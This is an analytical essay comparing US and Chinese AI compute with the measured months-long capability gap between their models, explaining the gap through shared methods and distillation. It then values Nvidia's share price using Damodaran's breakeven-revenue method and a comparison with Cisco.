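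**One developer's share** of the world's AI compute is usually small. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was 10–15% of the AI compute running in the world, depending on how long new chips take to install. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts. The estimates for its rivals are rougher.

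| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million | Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | an internal OpenAI memo, and 500,000 H100e at one Amazon campus |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million | outside estimates that Meta splits its chips evenly between AI models and recommender systems |
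| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | two data centres in Memphis and some smaller sites |

Together these five probably used less than half of the world's compute, and their shares of it change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e.

Chinese developers have far less compute than leading American ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had access to about as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, even when the Chinese total includes the median estimate of smuggled chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

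Research and training use only part of a developer's compute, and most of that part goes to experiments rather than to the final run that produces the model the public sees. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

The amount of work a given set of chips does depends on how heavily they are used and for how long. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful case because outsiders can watch it grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100e, based on satellite pictures of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the types of chip available. Epoch judges that a building is running when the pictures show its fans turning. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, xAI's parent company. It has about as much computing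 power as the cluster of 36,000 Nvidia chips that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia.

Even so, Horinger could carry out a very large training run. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Horinger would finish a run of that size in about a month if all its chips worked on it at the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for its own training run. The chips are spread over several buildings, so the run would take longer in practice. Training xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, would take about eight months at Horinger and about 17 days at Colossus 2. So a single run of GPT-5's size was within China's reach by late 2026, but running hundreds of large experiments alongside it, and serving users too, would be much harder.

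Algorithmic efficiency has improved greatly. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the operations that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while GPT-4 scores 126. The gain comes from better data as well as better algorithms.

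### Turning a ratio into months

A ratio of chips can be restated as a delay. Suppose the leader's stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the follower has 1/*R* as much compute. Going back *t* years, the leader's stock was smaller by a factor of *g*^*t*. The leader therefore had what the follower has now when *g*^*t* was equal to *R*, which gives

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

With a ratio of 7 and growth of 3.3 times a year, *t* is 1.95 / 1.19, or about 1.6 years.

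| American lead | Months behind, at 3.3 times a year | Months behind, at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 14 | 17 |
| 5 to 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 7 to 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 14 to 1 | 27 | 33 |

When growth is slower, the same ratio means a longer lead in months, because the leader took longer to build up its advantage. The growth rate should therefore come from the years when the leader was building its stock, which makes 3.3 the better choice for figures from the end of 2025.

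The same calculation works for individual developers. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 had 170,000 H100e. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold each year, it had that much about 20 months earlier, in the spring of 2024.

These delays are in compute only. If compute were all that mattered, China's best models at the end of 2025 would have resembled American models from between late 2023 and late 2024.

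### How far behind are China's models?

Epoch AI finds that between 2023 and December 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on its index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the top of the index was American.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures the gap in a similar way. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about as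 capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. Its account and CAISI's differ mainly in the tests they used. CAISI included a programming test it had never published and a reasoning test with hidden questions, and it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. V4 Pro scored 44% on the programming test, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

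The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed a steady one. This is a fair reason for caution about CAISI's trend line, but its estimate of an eight-month gap is easier to defend because it is close to Epoch AI's average.

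CAISI's next result was also less favorable to the United States. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar to an American model from December 2025 and matched one from February 2026 on hacking tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart but were released roughly eight months apart, so the lag in months depends a lot on how fast the leading models are improving.

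The lag between open and closed models differs from the lag between countries, because OpenAI has published open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. But when the best open model is Chinese, as it seems to have been for most of 2026, the best Chinese model overall must be at least as good, so the national lag on the same tests can't be longer than the lag between open and closed models.

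Stanford's AI Index for 2026 uses Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) is probably based on this narrowing. But vote margins understate the differences between models. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

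Percentage gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret, because a percentage of a test score has no fixed meaning. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. By then Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and American companies had released stronger models, so the larger gap does not mean that Chinese AI had got worse. A lag in months has a definite meaning, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes as how long one country takes to develop the same capabilities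 as another.

| Source | Date of the result | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | index of many tests, by country | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | since January 2026 | same index, open against closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | nine tests in five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | similar tests, GLM-5.2 | 6 months (4 in hacking) |
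| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | open against closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford, in *US vs China* | 2026 report | votes on answers | 2.7 points |

The newest estimates of the lag are a little longer again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months. Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

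All of these lags are measured from public release dates, and American companies sometimes hold models back. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its strongest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is longer than the measured one.

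### Why is the gap shorter than the chips suggest?

If compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 2 to 1. That leaves a factor of about 2.5 to explain if the real ratio is 5 to 1, and a factor of 7 if it is 14 to 1.

#### Methods spread

AI developers learn from each other's papers and by hiring each other's researchers, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough for them to reproduce it. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several rivals released similar models. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

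Epoch AI doubts that copying explains much. American companies copy Chinese methods too, and if both sides benefit equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. This is right about the ratio, but shared methods still shorten the delay. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, for everyone at once. The leader's effective compute then grows by 3.3 × 3, or about tenfold a year, so a given ratio corresponds to less time. The delay is ln *R* / ln 9.9 years, which gives 8 months for a compute ratio *R* of 5, 10 months for 7 and 14 months for 14. The threefold yearly improvement is only an assumption, but any substantial rate of shared progress makes the delay much shorter than it would be from growth in chips alone.

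In practice, followers learn new methods late. A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

#### Training on rivals' answers

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from leading American models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on such extraction. The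 committee was arguing for tougher measures, and several of the Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their gains.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into models of different sizes. On a hard mathematics test, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

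A model also learns less about long practical tasks from another model's answers, and has to learn them by trial and error on its developer's own chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this pattern. In July 2026 it ranked first for web page design on Arena, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of exploiting 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so on 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause, but a shortage of compute for trial-and-error training would produce much the same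 results.

A company that uses distillation, training its model on the answers of a rival's model, can get close to the rival but has trouble passing it. If distillation matters most, compute still largely determines who leads, but has much less effect on the size of the lead.

#### Scarcity as a spur

Chinese developers may be better at saving compute because they have to be. DeepSeek has produced several widely admired techniques for this. A company with a smaller training run also loses less when a risky idea fails. But experiments are the main way to find better methods, and they need compute. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty, produced the modern language model and the first reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does.

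American companies may find it harder to attract talent in future. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in the last year, according to The Next Web (2026). But so far there is little reason to think that Chinese companies find new methods faster than American ones.

#### Divided compute

The United States splits its compute among many companies and uses much of it to serve users, so no single laboratory can use the national total. This would explain a short gap between American and Chinese models only if China's compute were more concentrated or less taken up by users. The evidence suggests the opposite for the start-ups that made most of China's best recent models. Anthropic has more than 10 times the compute of MiniMax and Z.ai combined, a larger lead than the likely national one of 4 to 7 times in usable compute. Alibaba and ByteDance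 have more chips than the start-ups, so the way the United States divides its compute may help explain how they keep up.

#### Smaller gains at larger scale

Extra compute may also buy less than it used to. Epoch AI lists training compute alongside scores on its index.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
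| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

xAI used about 120 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and gained 2.4 points, less than the uncertainty in either score. This looks like a strong argument that scale has stopped paying. But xAI seems to have been unusually wasteful, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations, and the figures for both models are speculative. The table also counts only the final training run. OpenAI presumably learned how to train GPT-5 so cheaply from experiments, which used far more compute than the run itself. The figures show that the size of the final run is a poor predictor of quality among recent models. They say little about whether a developer's total compute still matters.

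#### Tests that run out of room

On the three mathematics tests that CAISI uses, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, as did nearly every leading American model. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. When models all score near the maximum, a test shows almost no gap between them, however large the real one is, so the average gap over many tests shrinks as more of them become too easy.

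Developers also tune models to well-known tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and calls this standard practice across the industry. It describes GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but the model as probably narrower than its American rivals. Since American companies also tune their models, tuning distorts the comparison only if Chinese companies do more of it. CAISI's results suggest that they may, since DeepSeek was two months behind on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's.

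### Do the explanations add up?

Shared methods and distillation together could be enough for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, when the leader's compute grows fourfold a year.

| Assumption | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 20 |
| Shared methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year | 11 |
| Distillation saves the follower a further factor of 3 | 6 |

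The factors of 3 are guesses, and they affect the answer a lot. If both were 2, the delay would be 9 months, and if both were 4, it would be 4 months. That covers almost the whole range of measured gaps, so Chinese models can be only months behind even if compute is important. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly concludes that "it all comes down to compute", yet its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028, partly because Chinese spies steal American methods and models.

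### The case that compute counts for little

A sceptic can accept all of this and still point to the results. For three years the United States has had several times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models have been only months behind. The gap on Epoch AI's index did not widen steadily, even during the largest building programme in the industry's history. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking and cost 40% less to use, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

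Customers seem to agree that the remaining difference often doesn't matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. So a buyer who needs a program written may not care that a better model exists. And if methods and answers leak within months, each extra billion dollars spent on American compute also helps China build its next model.

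The choice of tests and the short period weaken this evidence. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, because American companies released several stronger models in between. The hidden tests show larger gaps than the public ones, and Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening. Chinese developers also had access to rented and smuggled Nvidia chips throughout, so nobody has yet seen how they would do with far fewer chips.

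### The case that the advantage shows up elsewhere

Lennart Heim made the opposing argument in a May 2025 article for RAND, an American research organisation. He accepted that Chinese models were closing the gap but thought America's real advantage lay elsewhere. He concluded that a compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*).

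On this view, comparing the best model from each country misses most of what compute does. Copying a model's abilities may take little compute, but every answer uses chips. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times the compute, that country can serve about seven times as many users, or give each user more computing time. The same goes for agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own and use far more compute than a chat. A country with more chips can also run more experiments.

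Revenue offers some evidence that more compute produces better AI. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But lower Chinese prices and a shortage of customers willing to pay must each account for part of that difference.

Open weights are a harder problem for Heim's argument. An American company can download GLM-5.3 and run it on American chips, so a Chinese model can reach users without any Chinese compute. House Homeland Security Committee investigators found that American businesses already use such models widely. But the cloud company that owns the chips collects the fees and can switch to another model at any time. Chinese developers also need their own compute to serve customers who use their models directly.

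Research by AI agents could eventually matter more than either users or revenue. Epoch AI thinks AI models help AI researchers noticeably but not yet decisively, and expects that to change within a few years. A company with ten times the compute could then run ten times as many automated researchers. Its methods would improve faster than anyone else's, so the capability gap would widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same, and the formula for the delay would no longer hold.

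Qian (2026) would object to treating any of this as an existing lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she complains that people in Washington mistake resources for useful capabilities. She is writing about Chinese resources such as electricity, but the warning also applies to American chips, which don't produce better models if they sit idle or are used to choose advertisements.

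### What would separate the two views?

The best test is already under way, because the American rule of November 2026 could cut Chinese companies off from the chips they rent abroad. If the lead in usable compute rose from about 5 to 1 to almost 9 to 1 as a result, China's models would fall a further five or six months behind if compute alone determined progress. The extra delay would be two or three months if methods keep spreading at the threefold rate assumed above, and close to zero if compute has little effect on progress.

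According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has delayed its model releases because it has less access to advanced chips. This is early evidence that reduced access to chips matters, but the accounts are unconfirmed and concern only one company.

American companies began to make distillation harder at about the same time. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and leading models' reasoning has become harder to see. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the cause could be lost compute, harder distillation, or both. Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the two. Alibaba and ByteDance rely heavily on rented Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's. If Alibaba and ByteDance fall further behind than DeepSeek, lost compute is the more likely cause. If all three fall behind by about the same amount, harder distillation is more likely.

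Even then, the effect would be hard to see, because two or three months is less than the difference between CAISI's April estimate for DeepSeek and the lowest British estimate three months later. Only tests with hidden questions, repeated on each new generation of models, are likely to detect it.

Testing Heim's version, that the advantage lies in scale, requires other measurements, above all how many tokens each country's companies process and what share of them comes from agents. If Chinese companies matched American models on hidden tests but had to ration use or raise prices, he would be right. If they matched the models and also served comparable numbers of users, at home and on other people's chips, the American lead in compute would be worth much less than its size suggests.

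## How does a chip firm's share price express expected profit?

The argument from share prices starts with the claim that Nvidia's value reflects the profits investors expect. Testing that claim requires using discounting to work back from the share price to the profits it implies.

A payment in the future is worth less than the same payment now, because investors could put today's money to work in the meantime. Suppose they require a return of 9% a year:

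- $100 in one year is worth 100 ÷ 1.09 = $92 today.
- $100 in ten years is worth 100 ÷ 1.09^10 = $42 today.

The cost of equity is the return that investors require for holding a share, here 9%. A company's shares are a claim on all the cash it will ever pay its owners, so their total value is the sum of those payments, discounted at the cost of equity. If the payments grow at a steady rate forever, the sum is next year's payment divided by the cost of equity minus the growth rate. A company that pays $100 next year and 4% more each year after is worth 100 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04), or $2,000.

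Less than 40% of that $2,000 comes from the first ten years of payments. So even after its growth has slowed, most of the value of a company like Nvidia depends on chips that nobody has designed yet.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, teaches that something can change a company's value only by changing its cash flows or their risk. A technical lead therefore matters to shareholders only to the extent that it brings in cash or makes that cash more certain.

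### The revenue behind a $5 trillion valuation

Most valuations start from a forecast of profits and end with a value. In late 2025, Damodaran, in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, went the other way. He took Nvidia's market capitalisation of $5 trillion and calculated how much yearly revenue would justify it, which he calls the breakeven revenue. This formula reproduces his results:

*R* = *M*(*r* − *g*) / [*m*(1 + *g*)(1 − *g*/*ROE*)]

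| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | market capitalisation | $5 trillion |
| *r* | cost of equity | 9% |
| *g* | yearly growth, forever | 4% |
| *m* | net margin, the share of revenue left as profit | 53% |
| *ROE* | return on equity, the yearly profit per dollar of shareholders' money in the business | 64.4% |

The result is about $483 billion a year. It is easier to see why by running the calculation forwards:

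1. Revenue of $483 billion at a 53% margin gives a profit of $256 billion.
2. A year later, after 4% growth, the profit is $266 billion.
3. To keep growing at 4%, the company has to reinvest some of its profit. If each reinvested dollar earns 64 cents a year, it needs to reinvest about 6% (4 ÷ 64.4), which leaves $250 billion for shareholders.
4. Dividing $250 billion by 5%, the gap between the cost of equity and growth, gives $5 trillion.

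Nvidia's revenue was far below $483 billion in late 2025, so Damodaran assumed that the company would take five years to reach a steady state and that shareholders would meanwhile receive 2% of the market value each year in cash. Shareholders require a 9% annual return, so the value of their shares has to rise by the other 7% a year. Over five years, the market value has to grow from $5 trillion to $7 trillion (5 × 1.07^5), which raises the breakeven revenue to $678 billion.

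The answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. The table varies the cost of equity and the margin and keeps his other inputs the same.

| Cost of equity | Breakeven revenue | With half the margin | After a five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $387 billion | $774 billion | $518 billion |
| 9% | $483 billion | $967 billion | $678 billion |
| 10% | $580 billion | $1,160 billion | $852 billion |

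Changing the cost of equity by one percentage point changes the breakeven revenue by about a fifth, because that revenue depends on the gap between the cost of equity, *r*, and the growth rate, *g*, which is only five points. Lowering the growth rate from 4% to 3% has almost the same effect as raising the cost of equity from 9% to 10%. The 9% is a judgement. Damodaran estimated that investors required about 8% from the average large American company in November 2025, and the slides that go with his essay, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, add a point for Nvidia's higher risk.

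High margins are a large part of why Nvidia can be worth so much. According to Damodaran, a discount retailer with a 5% margin and a 10% return on equity would need revenue of about $8 trillion to be worth $5 trillion. He also compared how fast the largest companies had to grow over five years to justify their prices, and found that Saudi Aramco, the oil company, needed growth of 0.6% a year while Tesla needed 86%. A high market value can therefore reflect profits that a company already earns or future profits that may never come.

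He asked whether each breakeven figure was possible, plausible and probable. When he wrote, Nvidia's value had fallen to $4.3 trillion. To justify that value, it needed about $590 billion in revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He called this possible and plausible, but thought competition would make it improbable.

### Nvidia's results since then

Nvidia has grown much faster than 26% a year. On 17 November 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $463 billion. To reach $590 billion by 2030, annual revenue would then need to grow by only about 6% a year.

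Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, plus or minus 3%, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. At that rate, revenue over 52 weeks would be $483 billion, the amount that would have justified a value of $5 trillion in 2025.

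Yet Nvidia is now worth much less than that. Its shares closed at $138.81 on 4 December 2026, giving it a market capitalisation of $3.351 trillion, according to Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*. AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* reports that this was 42% below the 6 October close of $239.24. The next table applies the 2025 inputs to three dates. The October market value is that day's share price multiplied by about 24.1 billion shares.

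| | Market value | Breakeven revenue | After a five-year wait | Latest quarter's revenue, times four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | $5.0 trillion | $483 billion | $678 billion | $228 billion |
| 6 October 2026 | $5.8 trillion | $558 billion | $783 billion | $385 billion |
| 4 December 2026 | $3.35 trillion | $324 billion | $454 billion | $463 billion |

In November 2025, Nvidia's market value implied twice the revenue it had at the time. By December 2026, its revenue had doubled and its market value had fallen by a third, so the implied revenue was 30% below what it had. Even the five-year figure was slightly below its current pace.

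The 53% net margin still seems about right for this comparison. Nvidia's net margin was 56% in the latest quarter, but the company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. If taxes and other items stay in proportion, the net margin would return to about 53%.

The 9% cost of equity is more doubtful, because Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, writes that interest rates have soared over the past year. At 10%, the breakeven revenue on 4 December would be $389 billion, and at 11% it would be $454 billion. Nvidia's current revenue pace still exceeds both, but shareholders benefit only if that pace lasts.

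Nvidia's accounts are also in some doubt. The company missed the deadline for its full quarterly report and disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a large accounting error could go unnoticed. CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* reports that Nvidia is re-examining some shipments of controlled products to Taiwan and how it accounted for them. Nvidia says the weaknesses have caused no errors in its published statements, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. An error would have to exceed $139 billion to bring yearly revenue of $463 billion below $324 billion, so the weaknesses matter more for investors' trust than for this calculation.

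The results also show how hard the industry is to forecast. In 2025, Damodaran assumed that the AI chip market would grow from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2034, and that Nvidia's share would fall from 80% to 60%, which would give it $300 billion in revenue. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone is now running at about $430 billion a year. Some of that is networking equipment, but the market has come close to his 2034 figure about eight years early.

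### Can all the prices be right at once?

Damodaran makes a broader objection, which he calls the **big market delusion**. When a new market looks huge, investors in each company can plausibly expect that company to win a large part of it. Each share price then looks reasonable on its own, but justifying all of them together would take more revenue than the market can provide. He has described the same pattern among dot-com companies, cannabis growers and online advertising companies.

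High valuations for several AI developers could together imply more revenue than the market is likely to provide. Damodaran estimates in Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah Moment’* that a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic would require about $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue within ten years. If OpenAI were worth as much and had similar margins, the two would need $2.4 trillion a year between them. He forecast that the world would spend $2.5 to $3 trillion on all AI products and services in 2034, so Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer would have to share the rest.

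Nvidia depends on the same market. His forecast assumed that chips would cost about a fifth of what customers spend on AI products. At that ratio, $430 billion a year of Nvidia data-centre equipment would require more than $2 trillion a year in spending on AI products. He puts actual worldwide spending at about $250 billion, which is less than Nvidia receives from its data-centre customers each year.

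Damodaran explains that the way accounting treats chips can raise companies' combined profits for a while. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of Nvidia chips that will last five years. Nvidia records $100 billion of revenue at once and, at a 56% margin, $56 billion of profit. The cloud company records a cost of only $20 billion a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profits rise by $36 billion even if nobody has yet paid for an AI product. If the cloud company then stops buying, Nvidia's profit from it disappears, while the $20 billion annual cost continues for four more years. Damodaran thinks this effect has raised the total profits of American companies and supported share prices.

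One argument in Nvidia's favor is that it sells to nearly every large developer and gets paid whether or not the customer succeeds. Damodaran accepted this argument when he called Nvidia's side of the industry safer, according to Mishra (2026), in *Top Valuation Expert Says AI Market Needs 'Trillions In Revenue'*. The $250 billion also leaves out much of the money the chips help earn, because Google and Meta use them to choose advertisements and posts, and that income counts as advertising revenue.

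This reply is more convincing about the profits Nvidia has already earned than about its future profits. If customers' revenue doesn't catch up, they will order fewer chips, and Nvidia's share price depends mostly on orders many years away. The objection is therefore a strong warning about the later 2020s, but investors could not have used it to decide when to sell. Anyone who sold because of it in late 2025 would have missed a year in which Nvidia's profits doubled.

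Damodaran acted on his view of Nvidia's share price. He bought shares in 2018, for reasons unrelated to AI, and sold them in four steps. He says he made the last sale "earlier this year", while Mishra dates it to the end of 2025. He told interviewers that too much had to go right for a buyer to break even, which was a judgment about the price rather than about Nvidia's business.

In November 2026 Aswath Damodaran estimated that Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion and placed an order to buy at $140 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *'Dean Of Valuation' Says Nvidia Is 30% Below Fair Value*. The shares closed below $140 on 4 December, so if the order was still open, he probably owns Nvidia shares again.

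Other analysts using similar methods reach quite different values. Morningstar's *This US AI champion's stock is too cheap to ignore*, written before the November fall, gives $280 a share, or about $6.8 trillion. That is 40% above Damodaran's estimate, although some of the difference comes from events between the two estimates. Morningstar rates the uncertainty of its estimate as very high.

### Customers that Nvidia helps to finance

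Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's holdings in other firms totaled $109.7 billion at the end of October 2026, with $44.2 billion in listed companies and $65.5 billion mainly in private ones. If these customers spend Nvidia's investment on its chips, some of Nvidia's revenue is money it supplied.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in the start-up, and it is out only the roughly $2.5 billion that the chips cost to make. If the start-up fails, Nvidia has lost only that $2.5 billion in cash. Either way, the revenue doesn't show that an outside customer wanted the chips enough to pay for them with its own money.

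But the amounts look too small to explain Nvidia's revenue. Even if all $109.7 billion had come back as chip orders within the past year, removing it would cut the yearly pace from $463 billion to about $353 billion, still above the $324 billion that the December price requires. The real effect should be smaller, because Nvidia built up these holdings over several years and their value probably includes paper gains. The largest buyers of its chips are hyperscalers, which have their own profits to spend.

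But a stake from Nvidia can also help a start-up borrow from others, so the orders that depend on Nvidia's support could exceed the amount it invested. Damodaran expects short-lived trouble from the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership to cost its shareholders 5% to 10% in most cases, but he thinks pulling back from financing customers could do much more damage to the company's growth and margins.

The investments also distort reported profit. Nvidia's net income was 94% of its operating income, the profit from the business itself before tax and investment results, in the quarter before last and 84% in the latest quarter. Tax alone should take more than 6%, so the earlier quarter probably included large gains on shares in other companies. An analyst who multiplied that quarter's profit by four would have treated those gains as recurring every quarter.

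### The comparison with Cisco

Cisco sold much of the equipment that carried internet traffic in the 1990s, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $550 billion. By late 2002 its shares had lost more than 80% of their value, and they did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025, although the internet kept growing throughout. In Mint's *Aswath Damodaran predicts this for the future of AI*, Damodaran says that the great winner of that boom was Amazon, which sold things over the network, and that AI will probably follow the same pattern.

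Cisco's share price was much higher relative to profit than Nvidia's is. Cisco's annual report shows revenue of $18.9 billion and net income of $2.7 billion for the year to July 2000, so investors paid about 200 times a year's profit. At $3.35 trillion, they pay about 13 times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest pace. By the breakeven formula, Cisco would have needed about $200 billion of revenue to justify its price, more than ten times what it had. That calculation uses Cisco's margin of 14% and Nvidia's very high return on equity, an assumption that favors Cisco. In November 2025, Nvidia needed about twice the revenue it had then, and it now needs less than its present revenue.

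A low price relative to profit is less reassuring when the profit might not last, and the comparison with Cisco is more useful for showing that risk. Cisco's customers had been buying ahead of demand. When investors stopped funding those customers, orders collapsed, and Cisco went from a large profit to a loss within a year. Its sales fell by about 15% the year after. If Nvidia's profits halved, its shares would trade at 26 times profit instead of 13 at the same share price.

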